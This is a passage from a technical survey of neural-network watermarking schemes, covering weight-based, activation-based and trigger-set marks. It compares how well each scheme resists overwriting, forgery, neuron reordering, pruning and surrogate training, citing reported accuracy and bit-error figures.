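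To read bit i, the verifier subtracts the stored, unmarked weights from the suspect's weights and takes the dot product of the difference with code i. With R weights, bit i contributes γR. The other bits use unrelated codes, so their contributions mostly cancel, leaving noise of about γ√(PR) for P bits. The signal is therefore about √(R/P) times the noise.

Writing a mark after training becomes feasible when the verifier subtracts the original weights. In Uchida's failed attempt, each projection already had some value before the owner changed the weights, and the change had to be large enough to overcome that value. Subtraction removes this starting value.

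The message also gets an error-correcting code that doubles its length, plus 200 known bits that the verifier uses to estimate the noise. A 152-bit text therefore becomes 504 bits. In a network with 198,656 weights, the signal is about 20 times the noise from the other bits. Marking that network took 11 seconds and checking it took two. Test accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 97.57% to 97.45%. VGG-16, a larger image classifier, carried a one-kilobyte picture, or about 8,000 bits.

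Pagnotta and colleagues report that they recovered the full message after 1,000 more rounds of training on fresh data, after four variants of a dedicated removal tool, and after pruning 99% of VGG-16's weights. Only the pruning results up to about 50% apply to a network worth stealing, because the classifier was still 80.66% accurate at 50% but no better than chance at 75%.

The stored original is weak evidence because an expert has to take the owner's word that it is the true unmarked network, and a false claimant could also produce a file and call it the original. The owner would need to have deposited the file, or a dated digest of it, with someone trustworthy beforehand.

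In *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking* (2025), Sangeeth, Nicolazzo and colleagues also read their mark from weight differences. They add a sequence generated by the logistic map, x → r·x·(1 − x), to one layer. The map is chaotic for the values of r they use. The verifier then searches for the starting value and the r that best reproduce the differences. The mark consists of those two numbers, with no separate message. They tested the method on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, so its behaviour in large networks is unknown.

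### Overwriting and forgery

A thief who has the weights may try to write a new mark over the owner's. Nagai and colleagues tested this on Uchida's scheme, assuming the thief knew which layer to use. The table gives the share of bits in the owner's 256-bit mark that the extractor misread afterwards.

| Length of the new mark | 576 entries | 1,152 entries | 2,304 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 30.9% | 8.6% | 0.4% |
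| 512 | 41.0% | 23.8% | 6.6% |
| 1,024 | 51.1% | 42.9% | 19.9% |
| 2,048 | 52.7% | 50.7% | 35.5% |

The network's test error stayed at 8% or below in the two larger layers. This pattern is roughly what we would expect from the geometry, because a new 256-bit key acts on 256 of the directions in which w can move. Those are 44% of the directions in the smallest layer but only 11% in the largest.

Even the damaged marks can be useful evidence. With 30.9% of the bits wrong, 177 of 256 still match, and the p-value is below 10^−8. But the capacity bound from the previous section leaves at most 27 readable message bits, so a long customer number could not be recovered.

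Forgery is a more basic problem for Uchida's scheme. As with triggers, the p-value is valid only if the claimant fixed the key before seeing the network. But for almost any set of weights and any message, many keys X produce that message. Yao and colleagues had a forger look for a key to fit a marked ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights. The forged mark matched on 100% of its bits without any change to the weights.

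NeuralMark addresses both problems by making the message depend on the key. The owner draws a random key matrix and puts it through a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into an unpredictable string of bits. This hash is the message, and it also determines which weights carry the message. The owner writes the hash repeatedly alongside the layer's list of weights, keeps only the weights next to a 1, and repeats the process on the remaining weights. After four rounds, about one sixteenth of the weights remain. The owner averages them in groups to get w, and the rest follows Uchida's scheme.

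A forger can no longer choose a message and work backwards to a key, because any change to the key scrambles both the message and the selection of weights. In each new attempt, every bit independently has an even chance of matching. Yao and colleagues accept a claim when at least 226 of 256 bits (88.28%) match, which a random attempt achieves with probability about 2^−126. Their forged claims matched 48.56% and 49.41% of the bits.

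The selection also protects against overwriting. If two hashes are unrelated, each round halves the share of the owner's selected weights that the thief has also selected, leaving about 6% after four rounds. Yao and colleagues gave the thief the training data and the location of the marked layer. In one series of tests, the thief embedded a new mark at up to 1,000 times the owner's strength. All of NeuralMark's bits survived at every strength, while agreement with Uchida's mark fell to 53.9%, close to chance. After more aggressive retraining, which lowered the copy's accuracy by about two points, 92.18% of NeuralMark's bits still matched. Agreement fell below the threshold only when the retraining had badly damaged the network.

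More rounds of selection are not always better. After the same aggressive retraining, six rounds preserved 94.92% of the bits, but eight preserved only 89.84%. Each round leaves fewer weights to average, and much of the mark's robustness comes from averaging. With 80% of the layer pruned, 99.21% of the bits matched with averaging and 69.92% without it.

In these tests the thief's mark was also fully readable, so the stolen copy carried two valid marks. Yao and colleagues argue that only the owner can produce a version with a single mark.

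### Payloads in language models

Message length has not grown with the size of the network. The next table lists the longest messages tested with the schemes above.

| Scheme | Longest message | Network | Needed to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | 2,048 bits in one layer | Classifier, about 1.2 million weights | Key |
| Li, Tondi and Barni | 8,400 bits in three layers | Same design | Key |
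| Tondi and colleagues | 2,048 bits | 13 and 21 million weights | Key |
| Pagnotta and colleagues | About 8,000 bits | VGG-16 | Key and unmarked weights |
| Yao and colleagues | 2,048 bits | ResNet-18, about 11 million weights | Key |

With NeuralMark, accuracy on a 100-class task stayed between 75.84% and 76.51% for every message length from 64 to 2,048 bits, compared with 76.23% for an unmarked network. Yao and colleagues also marked the small and medium versions of GPT-2 with the standard 256 bits. These language models have about 124 million and 355 million weights, which is very small by 2026 standards. All the bits were readable, and the quality of the generated text changed little.

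Marks designed for language models vary widely in length. *SEAL* (2025) reports messages of 128 and 256 bits in its main tests and up to 1,024 in others. When the verifier could access the model's internals, at most 0.95% of the bits were wrong after fine-tuning and the other alterations tested. Without that access, the highest error rate for 256-bit messages was 4.10%, at which the capacity bound still allows about 190 message bits.

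*Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a mark of only 16 bits. Up to that length, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, barely changed. At 32 or 64 bits, perplexity rose above 150 and accuracy fell sharply. The method confines the mark to a small part of the model's internal space, which can hold only a limited number of bits however many weights the whole model has. Uchida's averaging creates the same kind of bottleneck on a smaller scale. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 customers if every bit is right, but an unrelated model would match all sixteen by chance once in 65,536 tries, which is a thin margin for an owner who checks many models.

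*PathMark* (2026) marks mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through a few of many sub-networks called experts. The owner trains the model to send a secret trigger input along a prearranged path through the experts. This makes the mark dynamic, unlike the others in this section except perhaps *SEAL*'s. One path carries 29.4 bits because there are about 700 million possible paths. Several marks can share the same six layers, and *PathMark* puts the practical limit at five to eight marks, or 150 to 235 bits in total. Up to that limit, each mark succeeds more than 92% of the time and false positives between marks stay below 8%. With 16 marks, the success rate is still 89%, but false positives reach 26%.

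## Reading activations, and when white-box checking is possible

A verifier who holds a suspect model can run it and read a mark from its activations instead of its weights. The owner can train the network so that a hidden layer's activations, one number per neuron, encode a message when the input comes from a secret set. The secret inputs are then part of the key.

### A message in the class averages

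Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar (2018) proposed the first mark of this kind in *DeepSigns*. In the late layers of a classifier, the activations for each class of input, such as pictures of cats or ships, cluster around their own centre. DeepSigns writes the message into the positions of some of these centres.

The owner chooses one or more classes, a random string of bits for each, and a secret random matrix A. Training then adds two penalties to the ordinary loss. One pulls each input's activations towards the centre of its own class and away from the other centres. The other is Uchida's penalty, with a class centre in place of the averaged weights. To read the mark, the verifier takes four steps:

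1. Select pictures of the marked classes from the training data. Rouhani and colleagues used about 1% of the data.
2. Run them through the suspect model and record the activations of the marked layer, which was the second to last in the experiments.
3. Average the activations for each class to estimate its centre.
4. Multiply each centre by A and read the bits from the signs, as in Uchida's scheme.

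Rouhani and colleagues argued that activations offer more flexibility than weights, whose capacity is bounded, but their messages were shorter than Uchida's. They embedded up to 64 bits in a small network for handwritten digits and up to 128 bits in each of two CIFAR-10 classifiers. Longer messages lowered accuracy and caused bit errors. The marked layer in two of the networks has 512 neurons, so a centre could hold about 1,000 bits under the limit of two bits per entry. The capacity was probably lower in practice because the next layer has to classify pictures from the same activations.

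The mark did little harm within those limits. The larger CIFAR-10 classifier reached 92.02% accuracy with a 128-bit mark and 91.42% without one. Every bit was still correct after 200 more rounds of training on the original data, and also after a new mark was written into the same layer. Rouhani and colleagues list much worse figures for Uchida's scheme, but those come from the smallest layer in Nagai and colleagues' overwriting test.

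A side-by-side pruning test gave the opposite result. In *Performance Comparison of Contemporary DNN Watermarking Techniques*, Chen, Rouhani and colleagues (2018) embedded a 128-bit string in the same layer of the same network with both DeepSigns and Uchida's scheme, and Uchida's mark was slightly more robust. They still rated DeepSigns the best scheme overall, but three of them had designed it.

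### A single formula, and an extractor that learns

*DICTION* (Bellafqira and Coatrieux, 2022) describes white-box watermarks with a single formula, Proj(Ext(M)) = b. Ext extracts features from the model M, Proj turns them into bits, and training adjusts M until the bits equal the message b. The schemes differ only in their choice of Ext and Proj.

| Scheme | Ext: features taken from the model | Proj: how they become bits |
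|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | Averaged filter weights | Random matrix |
| RIGA | A secret part of the averaged weights | Trained neural network |
| DeepSigns | Average activations for secret training pictures | Random matrix |
| DICTION | Activations for random-noise pictures | Trained neural network |

DICTION differs from DeepSigns in both columns. Bellafqira and Coatrieux replaced the training pictures because the two parts of the loss conflict on them. One part makes their activations unusual to carry the mark, while the other makes them resemble those of other pictures in the same class. Later training can therefore make the activations ordinary again and erase the mark. Noise pictures avoid this conflict because they belong to no class. The owner also doesn't have to store them, since the verifier can generate as many as necessary from a mean and a standard deviation.

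The extractor is a small network that the owner trains while marking the model. It must return the message when given the marked model's activations and a random string when given activations from the unmarked original. If it were trained only on the marked model's activations, it could learn to return the message for any input.

Bellafqira and Coatrieux embedded 256 bits in each of four classifiers. They read every bit correctly, even after 150 more rounds of training or after overwriting with a mark twice as long. In their own implementation of DeepSigns, also with 256 bits, 21% to 55% of the bits were wrong after the same retraining. The DeepSigns paper reported perfect results, but it used a shorter message and milder retraining, and Bellafqira and Coatrieux had to fill in details that they found unclear in its description of the method.

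One of their results matches the geometry of the previous section. The smallest classifier has only 64 neurons in the marked layer, and each of two class centres had to hold 128 bits, or two bits per entry. At that length, only half of all messages fit. DeepSigns got 12.5% of the bits wrong before anyone had altered the model, while DICTION got none wrong.

A trained extractor avoids the limit, but it also changes what the payload means. Uchida's matrix is random and contains no information about the message, so every bit has to come from the weights. The owner trains DICTION's extractor to output one particular message, so in principle the activations need only indicate whether the model is marked, and the extractor can supply the 256 bits. The bits from an unrelated model may also no longer behave like independent coin tosses. The binomial test would then give the wrong p-value, and the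 owner would have to measure the match rate on many unrelated models instead.

In *ActiveMark*, the verifier uses an encoder network to write a different 32-bit string into the suspect model's intermediate activations for each of 1,000 secret pictures. After the remaining layers have run, a decoder network tries to recover the string from the final output. The owner has trained the later layers of the marked model to let the strings through, which an unrelated model does not do. The 32,000 bits are test signals supplied by the verifier, so the model itself carries only a yes-or-no mark.

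The method worked well as a yes-or-no mark on large vision models. In copies retrained for new tasks, between 84% and 100% of the pictures passed the check. About half still passed after 40% of the weights were removed, and none passed in two unrelated models. Decoding accuracy depended heavily on the layer where the string was inserted. In the vision model CLIP, the decoder averaged 0.14 wrong bits out of 32 when the string was inserted at block 12, where unusually large activations first appear. When it was inserted at block 1 or 2, about 16 bits were wrong, which is no better than guessing.

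### FreeMark: fitting the key to the model

All these schemes change the model to fit a key. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *FreeMark*, do the reverse:

1. The owner runs a secret set of pictures through the finished model and averages one layer's activations into a list f.
2. The owner draws a random 512-bit message b and a random list μ as long as f.
3. A search finds a matrix A that turns μ into b.
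4. The owner computes d = αf − μ, where α is a scaling factor, and deposits A and d with a trusted third party.

To check a suspect model, the third party averages the model's activations on the same pictures to get f′, then computes A(αf′ − d). For an exact copy, αf′ − d equals μ, and the computation recovers the message. For any other model, the input to A is μ + α(f′ − f), and a large enough difference between f′ and f corrupts the recovered bits.

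If α were 0, the activations would drop out and the key would return the message for every model. Chen and colleagues require that A·d disagree with b in a minimum share of places, but this condition doesn't rule out α = 0. Their experiments suggest that the value they used was large enough. Networks with the same design and task, trained with different data or settings, had error rates of 47% to 52%. The original models had no errors, either before or after retraining that left some of the weights fixed.

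FreeMark is closer to a fingerprint with a message attached than to a watermark in the sense used here, because the owner places nothing in the network and all 512 bits are in the key. Anyone with a copy of the model can fit a key to it for any message, which is also how forgers could claim networks marked with Uchida's scheme. The evidence of ownership is therefore the date of the deposit, which must be earlier than anyone else's access to the model. An owner also cannot use FreeMark to trace a leak, because every customer's copy is identical.

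In return, the owner loses no accuracy, can protect a model that is already finished, and has no mark that a thief could overwrite.

### Where the weights can be had

All of these checks require a model whose internals the verifier can inspect. This is easiest when the weights are public, because the verifier can download them. Many developers publish their models' weights but may still want to know whether someone has republished a modified version in violation of the licence.

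Models that run on a customer's device or server are an intermediate case. The weights are stored there, but the file may be encrypted, and the verifier needs access to the machine. *ActiveMark* is meant for cases where a customer licenses a copy of such a model and then passes it on or builds it into a service.

A verifier cannot read the hidden activations of a model behind an ordinary prediction service, which returns only final answers. Rouhani and colleagues describe a verifier who sends the secret pictures to a remote provider and gets the activations back. For services that return only final answers, they add a separate mark in the network's output, which can carry only one bit.

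If a court orders the provider to disclose the model, the verifier has to check that the disclosed file is the one behind the service, for example by sending both the same inputs and comparing the answers. For a DeepSigns check, the owner also has to hand over some of the original training images, which may be confidential, while a DICTION check needs only noise.

### Putting the neurons back in order

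A verifier who has the weights may still find them in a different order than the owner left them. Neurons, like the filters in Uchida's layer, can be reordered without changing the network's outputs, as long as the next layer's weights are reordered to match. A layer of 512 neurons has about 10^1166 possible orders.

de Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2023), in *A hitchhiker's guide to white-box neural network watermarking robustness*, tested what reordering does to three schemes. They used two image classifiers, a network that labels the regions of a street scene and a network that compresses video. Performance did not change at all, but none of the marks was readable afterwards. For Uchida's scheme and DeepSigns, between 37.5% and 69% of the bits matched, against 50% for guessing. Someone who holds a copy needs no training data for this, and the model loses nothing.

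The schemes are vulnerable to reordering in different layers. Uchida's scheme averages weights across the filters of the marked layer, so reordering those filters doesn't affect the mark, but the averaged weights still follow the order of neurons in the previous layer. DeepSigns reads one number per neuron, so it is sensitive to reordering in the marked layer but not in the previous one. FreeMark reads activations in the same way and should have the same weakness.

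The remedy is to restore the neurons' order before reading the mark. De Sousa Trias and colleagues compare the weights of each neuron in the suspect model with those of every neuron in the owner's original, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. They move each neuron to the position of its closest match, then run the usual extractor. This made the marks readable again, even in copies that had also been retrained, pruned, disturbed with noise or stored at lower precision.

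An earlier remedy identified neurons by their responses to a set of special inputs. Its designers counted a result as a success if fewer than 40% of the bits were wrong, which de Sousa Trias and colleagues think reduces the mark to a single bit. The inputs also contained 163,840 secret numbers, more than the 73,728 weights in the layer they protected.

Realignment requires the owner to have kept the original model. If hundreds of neurons in the suspect model each match one in the original almost perfectly, that is strong evidence of copying even without reading the watermark. The watermark still helps to settle who copied whom, provided the owner can prove when they fixed the key.

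Reordering is one of several changes to a network's structure that leave its outputs intact. In *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested nine white-box schemes on copies that had surplus neurons as well as reordered ones. The copies covered four network designs, all trained on handwritten digits, and 37.5% to 63% of their watermark bits matched. The paper's recovery tool, CANON, runs probe inputs through the suspect model, finds the surplus neurons by their activation patterns, merges or removes them, and adjusts every later layer. It usually takes less than a minute and made no structural changes to unaltered models.

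Jiang and colleagues report 100% recovery when the cleaned-up network is matched to the original model. Without the original, only 33% to 61% of the bits matched for eight of the nine schemes, even after the clean-up, while at least 90% matched for RIGA. The clean-up presumably removes the surplus neurons without revealing the order of the rest.

### Surrogates have no weights to realign

Realignment cannot help with a surrogate, because its neurons have no counterparts in the original. A surrogate is trained only to match the original's final answers, and its hidden layers can settle into any arrangement that produces them. Marks in hidden activations therefore do not carry over by themselves, and neither do marks in the weights. A mark has to show in the answers to reach a surrogate. FreeMark's test on independently trained networks is a fair indication of this, since those networks had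 the same design and task and still gave about 50% errors. *ActiveMark* was tested on retrained and pruned copies, which start from the original's weights, so those tests do not show whether its mark would reach a surrogate.

### A mark that a person can judge

In the schemes so far, a court has to accept a count of matching bits and a threshold. *ClearStamp* (Krauß, Stang and Dmitrienko, 2024) proposed a mark that anyone can look at, a picture of four letters such as "ABCD". The verifier gets the picture by running the network backwards.

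A classifier normally takes a picture and returns one score per class. ClearStamp builds a second network with the same weights and the layers in reverse order, which takes a list of scores and returns a picture. The key is a list of random values between −10 and 10. The owner first trains the reversed network alone, for up to 10,000 steps, until it turns the key into a picture of the watermark letters. The owner then trains the classifier as usual, alternating with further steps on the reversed network so that the letters remain.

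The marked network classified handwritten digits with 88.37% accuracy, compared with 89.88% for an unmarked one. The picture it produced scored 0.95 on structural similarity, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The picture from an unmarked network had no visible letters and scored −0.06.

Judging by eye helps most when the mark is badly damaged. Krauß and colleagues considered an attacker who tried to remove the mark with access to the weights, the method and the keys. When the network's accuracy had fallen from 89.1% to 78.6%, the similarity score was only 0.11, which an unrelated picture could also reach, but the letters were still recognisable.

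ClearStamp can also carry long messages if the pictures show grids of black and white squares. Krauß and colleagues stored the 8,544-bit text of a software licence in the image classifier ResNet-18. After retraining, 4.45% of the bits were wrong even with error correction. If the errors were spread evenly, about three characters in ten would be wrong.

Reordering neurons should not disturb the mark, because the reversed network uses the same weights and the changes cancel out in both directions. Forgery also looks harder than with Uchida's scheme, since a key of ten numbers leaves little freedom to make an unmarked network produce a chosen picture. Both advantages are weaker in networks with skip connections, which add an earlier layer's output to a later one, because the key must then include stored activations. These depend on the order of the neurons and give a forger more to adjust.

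The tested networks were poor classifiers, which makes the results harder to generalise. ClearStamp's ResNet-18 was 62.87% accurate on CIFAR-10 after marking, whereas Bellafqira and Coatrieux started from one that was 90.85% accurate. A fully trained network may have less room for the letters.

A picture also has no p-value, and people easily see what they expect to see. Krauß and colleagues assume an observer who already knows the letters. It would be safer to ask someone who has not seen them to read the picture first. If the owner chose the four letters at random, a guess would get them all right about once in 457,000 tries.

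## Testing a model with secret queries

If a rival keeps a copied network on its own server, the owner of the original cannot read the copy's weights or backpropagate through it. The owner can only query it with a trigger set.

### A hundred abstract pictures

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, built the best-known scheme of this kind out of a security problem. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model so that certain inputs get answers of that person's choosing. Attackers plant backdoors in other people's models, but here the owner plants one in their own:

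1. Collect 100 abstract pictures that have nothing to do with the task.
2. Draw a class at random for each picture. One of the pictures got the label "automobile".
3. Train the network on its ordinary data, adding two trigger pictures to each batch of 100.
4. Later, send the 100 pictures to a suspect model and count how many of the recorded labels come back.

Adi and colleagues also formally define when a model has the backdoor. It must err on at most a small share ε of ordinary inputs and depart from the prearranged labels on at most the same share of triggers. Their test therefore accepts a claim only when nearly every trigger matches. Statistical significance requires far fewer matches, since 19 out of 100 already give p below 0.01 in a model with ten classes.

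| Task | Accuracy without the mark | Accuracy with it | Triggers matched without the mark | Triggers matched with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.42% | 93.81% | 7% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.01% | 73.67% | 1% | 100% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 66.64% | 66.51% | 0% | 100% |

The marked networks learned every trigger with almost no loss of accuracy because they are over-parameterised, with far more weights than the task needs. This is also why weights can carry a mark. Such networks can even memorise a whole training set with random labels. They can learn a few triggers that look nothing like the task's own pictures without moving the borders between the real classes much, so these triggers do little harm. However, Adi and colleagues warn that accuracy suffers if an owner keeps adding trigger sets.

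Watermarking can also make a model easier to fool in ways that test accuracy doesn't show. In *Reliable Model Watermarking* (2024), Zhu, Liang and colleagues measured how easily small, deliberate changes to a picture fool marked models. They looked for a single change, covering less than 0.5% of the pixels, that would work on as many photographs as possible. It fooled an unmarked classifier 2.4% of the time, and classifiers marked with four earlier trigger schemes between 12% and 83% of the time. Adi's scheme was not among the four, but Zhu and colleagues argue that any mark based on memorised wrong answers creates such weaknesses.

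### Where triggers can come from

Le Merrer and colleagues used a different kind of trigger, pictures close to the border between two classes, where the predicted class depends heavily on the particular model. They ruled out ordinary pictures with correct labels because any good classifier gets them right, and arbitrary pictures with changed labels because these may damage the model.

To make these triggers, the owner alters normal pictures slightly in the direction of another class. Half of the trigger set is altered pictures that the model now gets wrong, and half is altered pictures that it still gets right. The owner then trains the model a little more until it labels all of them correctly, so this mark, unlike a backdoor, consists entirely of correct answers. The half that the model already got right keeps the border between classes from moving too far.

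An unrelated model may also give correct answers. In Le Merrer and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, some unmarked networks passed the check when the alterations were slight, but none passed at the strongest setting. Learning 100 triggers lowered one small network's accuracy by 0.8 points and had almost no effect on another's.

In 2018, Zhang and colleagues proposed three more sources of triggers, which Choi and colleagues describe and test. Content triggers are pictures from one class with a fixed secret pattern added, such as a white square in a particular place. Noise triggers carry a pattern of random noise instead. Unrelated triggers are pictures from a different domain. A network can learn the rule that any picture with the added pattern belongs to the owner's chosen class, but it has to learn Adi's random labels one by one.

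*ComMark* (2025) uses a particular form of JPEG compression as the trigger pattern. Pictures compressed this way triggered the watermark more than 99% of the time, while the other patterns tested triggered it at most 18.99% of the time.

ChainMarks uses a hash function to generate noise triggers from a secret key, so the owner needs to protect only the key. Choi and colleagues chose noise because it is far from natural pictures, and further training on natural pictures should leave the network's answers to noise mostly unchanged. The watermarks lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

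How far the triggers are from ordinary inputs strongly affects how well a watermark survives tampering. Distant triggers reduce accuracy only slightly and tend to survive further training, but they stand out among a service's normal queries, and a surrogate trained on normal queries gets no examples of them to learn from. Triggers near the ordinary data are harder to spot and more likely to carry over to a surrogate, but they can interfere with the model's real task, or an innocent model may respond to them in the same way.

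### A yes-or-no check for prediction services

A verifier with a trigger set already knows the expected labels and only checks whether the model returns enough of them, so the watermark is normally zero-bit. The triggers could carry a message if their labels were random rather than all the same, and Choi and colleagues class both ChainMarks and Adi's scheme as multi-bit. But a message is readable only if the model still returns most of its labels, while detection needs far fewer.

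This check suits prediction services because it requires only the label that every paying customer gets for each input. Le Merrer and colleagues note that Amazon charged $0.10 per 1,000 classifications in January 2018, so 100 triggers would have cost one cent. Ordinary customers are unlikely to notice the mark because they have no reason to send the triggers.

### Further training and pruning

Adi and colleagues tested whether triggers survive further training by someone who holds the weights, has as much data as the owner and trains for as long. They tried four variants of this training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Networks that had learned the triggers from the start matched roughly as many of them afterwards as before. Networks that had learned them only after ordinary training never did better than these, and in the harshest test on CIFAR-100 they lost a large share. This is a problem for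 an owner who wants to give each customer's copy its own trigger set, because adding triggers to a finished network takes much less computation than training a new network for every customer.

The same difference helps an owner when a thief adds a second trigger set to the stolen copy. After Adi and colleagues added 100 new triggers to a marked network and trained it further, the original triggers still worked, but the match rate for the new ones fell sharply.

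Networks matched fewer of their triggers after being retrained for a different task. After retraining on STL-10, another collection of photographs, a CIFAR-10 network still matched 72% of its triggers and a CIFAR-100 network matched 62%. An ImageNet network retrained on CIFAR-10 matched only 24%. That is still overwhelming evidence, because an unrelated model with 1,000 classes would match about one trigger in a thousand by chance, and the p-value for 24 matches out of 100 is below 10^−49.

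However, Adi and colleagues got these figures by restoring the network's original output layer before they sent the triggers. They had to do this because a retrained network usually answers with a new set of classes. A verifier needs the weights to swap the layer, so these are really white-box results. A remote service that runs the retrained copy may not have the labels that the owner recorded.

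Whether a watermark survives pruning depends on the network. Le Merrer and colleagues excluded copies with accuracy below 95% as too inaccurate to be useful. Among the remaining copies, those of two of their three digit classifiers always passed the check, in one case even with 75% of the weights removed. The third classifier, a recurrent network, never passed. With half its weights removed, it was still 98.7% accurate but had lost about 60 of its 100 triggers. After an attempt to overwrite the watermarks, the recurrent network passed 88% of the time and the other two always passed.

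### Queries that a service alters or refuses

A thief who runs the server can also interfere with the queries without changing the model. Choi and colleagues tried four ways of altering input images, and none defeated any of the five trigger schemes they compared.

Refusing suspicious queries is more effective. Zhu and colleagues tested a filter that rejects inputs unlike the task's usual data, assuming that the thief had 10% of the original training pictures. On ten classes of photographs, 61.4%, 52.8%, 36% and 1.2% of triggers still worked for the four earlier schemes. The 1.2% was for triggers made by blending two pictures. The 36% was for a scheme with random labels, where 36 matches out of 100 would still give a p-value below 10^−11.

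The filter also rejected legitimate images and lowered the service's accuracy by three to six points, which a commercial rival might not accept. But a refusal proves nothing, because an honest service may have its own reasons to reject strange inputs.

### Why surrogates lose their triggers

The four schemes above for digits and photos were mostly tested on copies of the marked network. Le Merrer and colleagues say that their method assumes an exact copy has leaked. Adi's definition of a durable backdoor has a similar limit. It requires that removing the mark take about as long as training an accurate network from any other starting point, so it doesn't protect against a thief who is willing to train a new one.

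Poursiami and colleagues trained surrogate networks from scratch on the labels that marked models returned. On all four datasets and for every type of model, including ordinary neural networks, the surrogates agreed closely with the originals on normal inputs, but their matches on the triggers were at chance level.

This happens because the thief sends ordinary inputs, which show where the model draws the borders between real classes. The triggers lie elsewhere, so the thief's data doesn't show how the model behaves on them.

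An experiment in *T2S* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fits this explanation. CIFAR-10 classifiers were watermarked with stamped triggers, which worked every time in the original models. In surrogates trained on 50,000 real pictures and the full probabilities that the original returned, the triggers worked 1.2% of the time. In surrogates trained on labels alone, they never worked. But when the thief had no real pictures and sent 20 million synthetic ones, the triggers worked 84.8% of the time, presumably because synthetic queries reach the unusual regions where the triggers lie.

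### Seventeen attacks on five schemes

Choi and colleagues compared ChainMarks with four older schemes under 17 kinds of attack. They counted a removal as successful if the copy kept at least 90% of the marked model's accuracy but had too few trigger matches to support an ownership claim. The table lists the CIFAR-10 figure before the CIFAR-100 figure.

| Scheme | Triggers still matching after attack, on average | Successful attacks out of 17 |
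|---|---|---|
| ChainMarks, hash-generated noise | 67% / 34% | 1 / 1 |
| Adi and colleagues, abstract pictures | 69% / 37% | 3 / 2 |
| Zhang and colleagues, stamped pictures | 58% / 33% | 6 / 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, noise pattern | 73% / 41% | 3 / 2 |
| Zhang and colleagues, unrelated pictures | 64% / 35% | 6 / 4 |

Of the 17 attacks, 16 try to remove the mark. The other is a forged ownership claim, which only ChainMarks resisted. All five schemes withstood pruning and lower-precision weights. The schemes that used stamped or unrelated pictures failed most often, usually after further training or in surrogate models.

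On average, Adi's scheme and the noise pattern both kept slightly more of their triggers than ChainMarks did. ChainMarks still comes out ahead, partly because it resists forgery and partly because its test requires fewer matches.

Transfer learning was the only removal attack that defeated ChainMarks, and it also defeated all the other watermarks. Choi and colleagues use the term for training a surrogate that starts from a network trained on another kind of data. Under this attack, ChainMarks' p-values were 0.012 on CIFAR-10 and 0.035 on CIFAR-100, both above the 0.01 limit. Choi and colleagues also concede that ChainMarks does not withstand knowledge distillation, which trains a surrogate to imitate a model's outputs, and that no existing technique is robust against either method.

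That concession is hard to reconcile with another row of their results, where ChainMarks and Adi's scheme both survive in surrogates trained from scratch on the model's answers. ChainMarks' lenient threshold may be part of the reason. On CIFAR-10 it accepts 12 matches out of 100, which a claimant with random labels would get by chance about 30% of the time. Choi and colleagues report p-values between 6 × 10^−3 and 10^−8 for the attacks that ChainMarks survived. On the scale of those p-values, some of the survivals on CIFAR-10 may therefore rest on only a dozen or so matches. Poursiami's results suggest that surrogates are the most likely cases.

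### Marks meant to reach a surrogate

Several schemes try to connect the triggers more closely to the main task, so that a surrogate learns both. Zhu and colleagues compared four of them with their own new scheme. The table shows the share of triggers that still worked on CIFAR-10 after each attack. In the pruning test, the remover had the weights and 20% of the training data. In the surrogate test, the thief queried the model with the training images.

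| How the scheme secures its triggers | After pruning and retraining | In a surrogate | Behind a query filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties them to normal pictures inside the network | 81.4% | 40.8% | 78.8% |
| Guards against small changes to the weights | 75.8% | 2.4% | 73.8% |
| Keeps them well away from class borders | 10.4% | 78.6% | 75.2% |
| Blends pictures from two classes | 79.4% | 87.8% | 34.2% |
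| Zhu and colleagues | 87.4% | 88.0% | 91.8% |

Each of the four older schemes does poorly in at least one column. In two of them, much of the watermark carried over to the surrogate, but the marked models were only about 85% accurate, compared with 94% for Zhu's. Both models mislabelled some of their own training pictures, and the thief copied those errors along with the rest of the models' behaviour. In a control without the mislabelled pictures, the share of the watermark that survived fell from 78.6% to 53.4% for one scheme and from 87.8% to 30.4% for the other.

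To show that a high survival rate can be misleading, Zhu and colleagues built a deliberately crude watermark by relabelling images of one class as another and training heavily on them. In the extreme case, the model mislabelled the whole class. Its surrogates then matched the triggers almost perfectly, and accuracy over all 100 classes fell by only about one point.

Their own scheme avoids wrong answers. The owner trains the model to correctly label realistic generated pictures that ordinary classifiers get wrong. The training also makes the model easier to imitate, for example by making its probabilities less extreme. Since an unrelated model may also get some of these pictures right, the verifier subtracts the tested model's score on a control group of similar pictures that the marked model still gets wrong. Unmarked models scored between −1% and 0.2% on this measure.

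The mark survived less well in surrogates trained on photographs (68%). Its lowest score on CIFAR-10 was 55.67%, after further training to make the copy harder to fool. Surrogates trained by querying with a different image dataset kept even more of the mark, 97% on CIFAR-10 and 94.67% on CIFAR-100.

Mei and colleagues take a more direct approach. The owner simulates the theft by training a surrogate on the marked model's answers, measures how many triggers the surrogate matches, and adjusts the marked model so that the next surrogate will match more. Their triggers were 500 pictures of trucks, stamped with a pattern, that the model learns to classify as frogs. Marking lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.05% to 89.54%. The next table gives the share of triggers that worked in surrogates trained on real pictures.

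| Scheme | CIFAR-10, full probabilities | CIFAR-10, labels only | CIFAR-100, full probabilities | CIFAR-100, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers tied to normal pictures | 15.0% | 0.6% | 50.8% | 3.6% |
| Earlier scheme with a rehearsal | 89.6% | 72.4% | 92.7% | 34.8% |
| Mei and colleagues | 99.9% | 97.6% | 95.4% | 68.7% |

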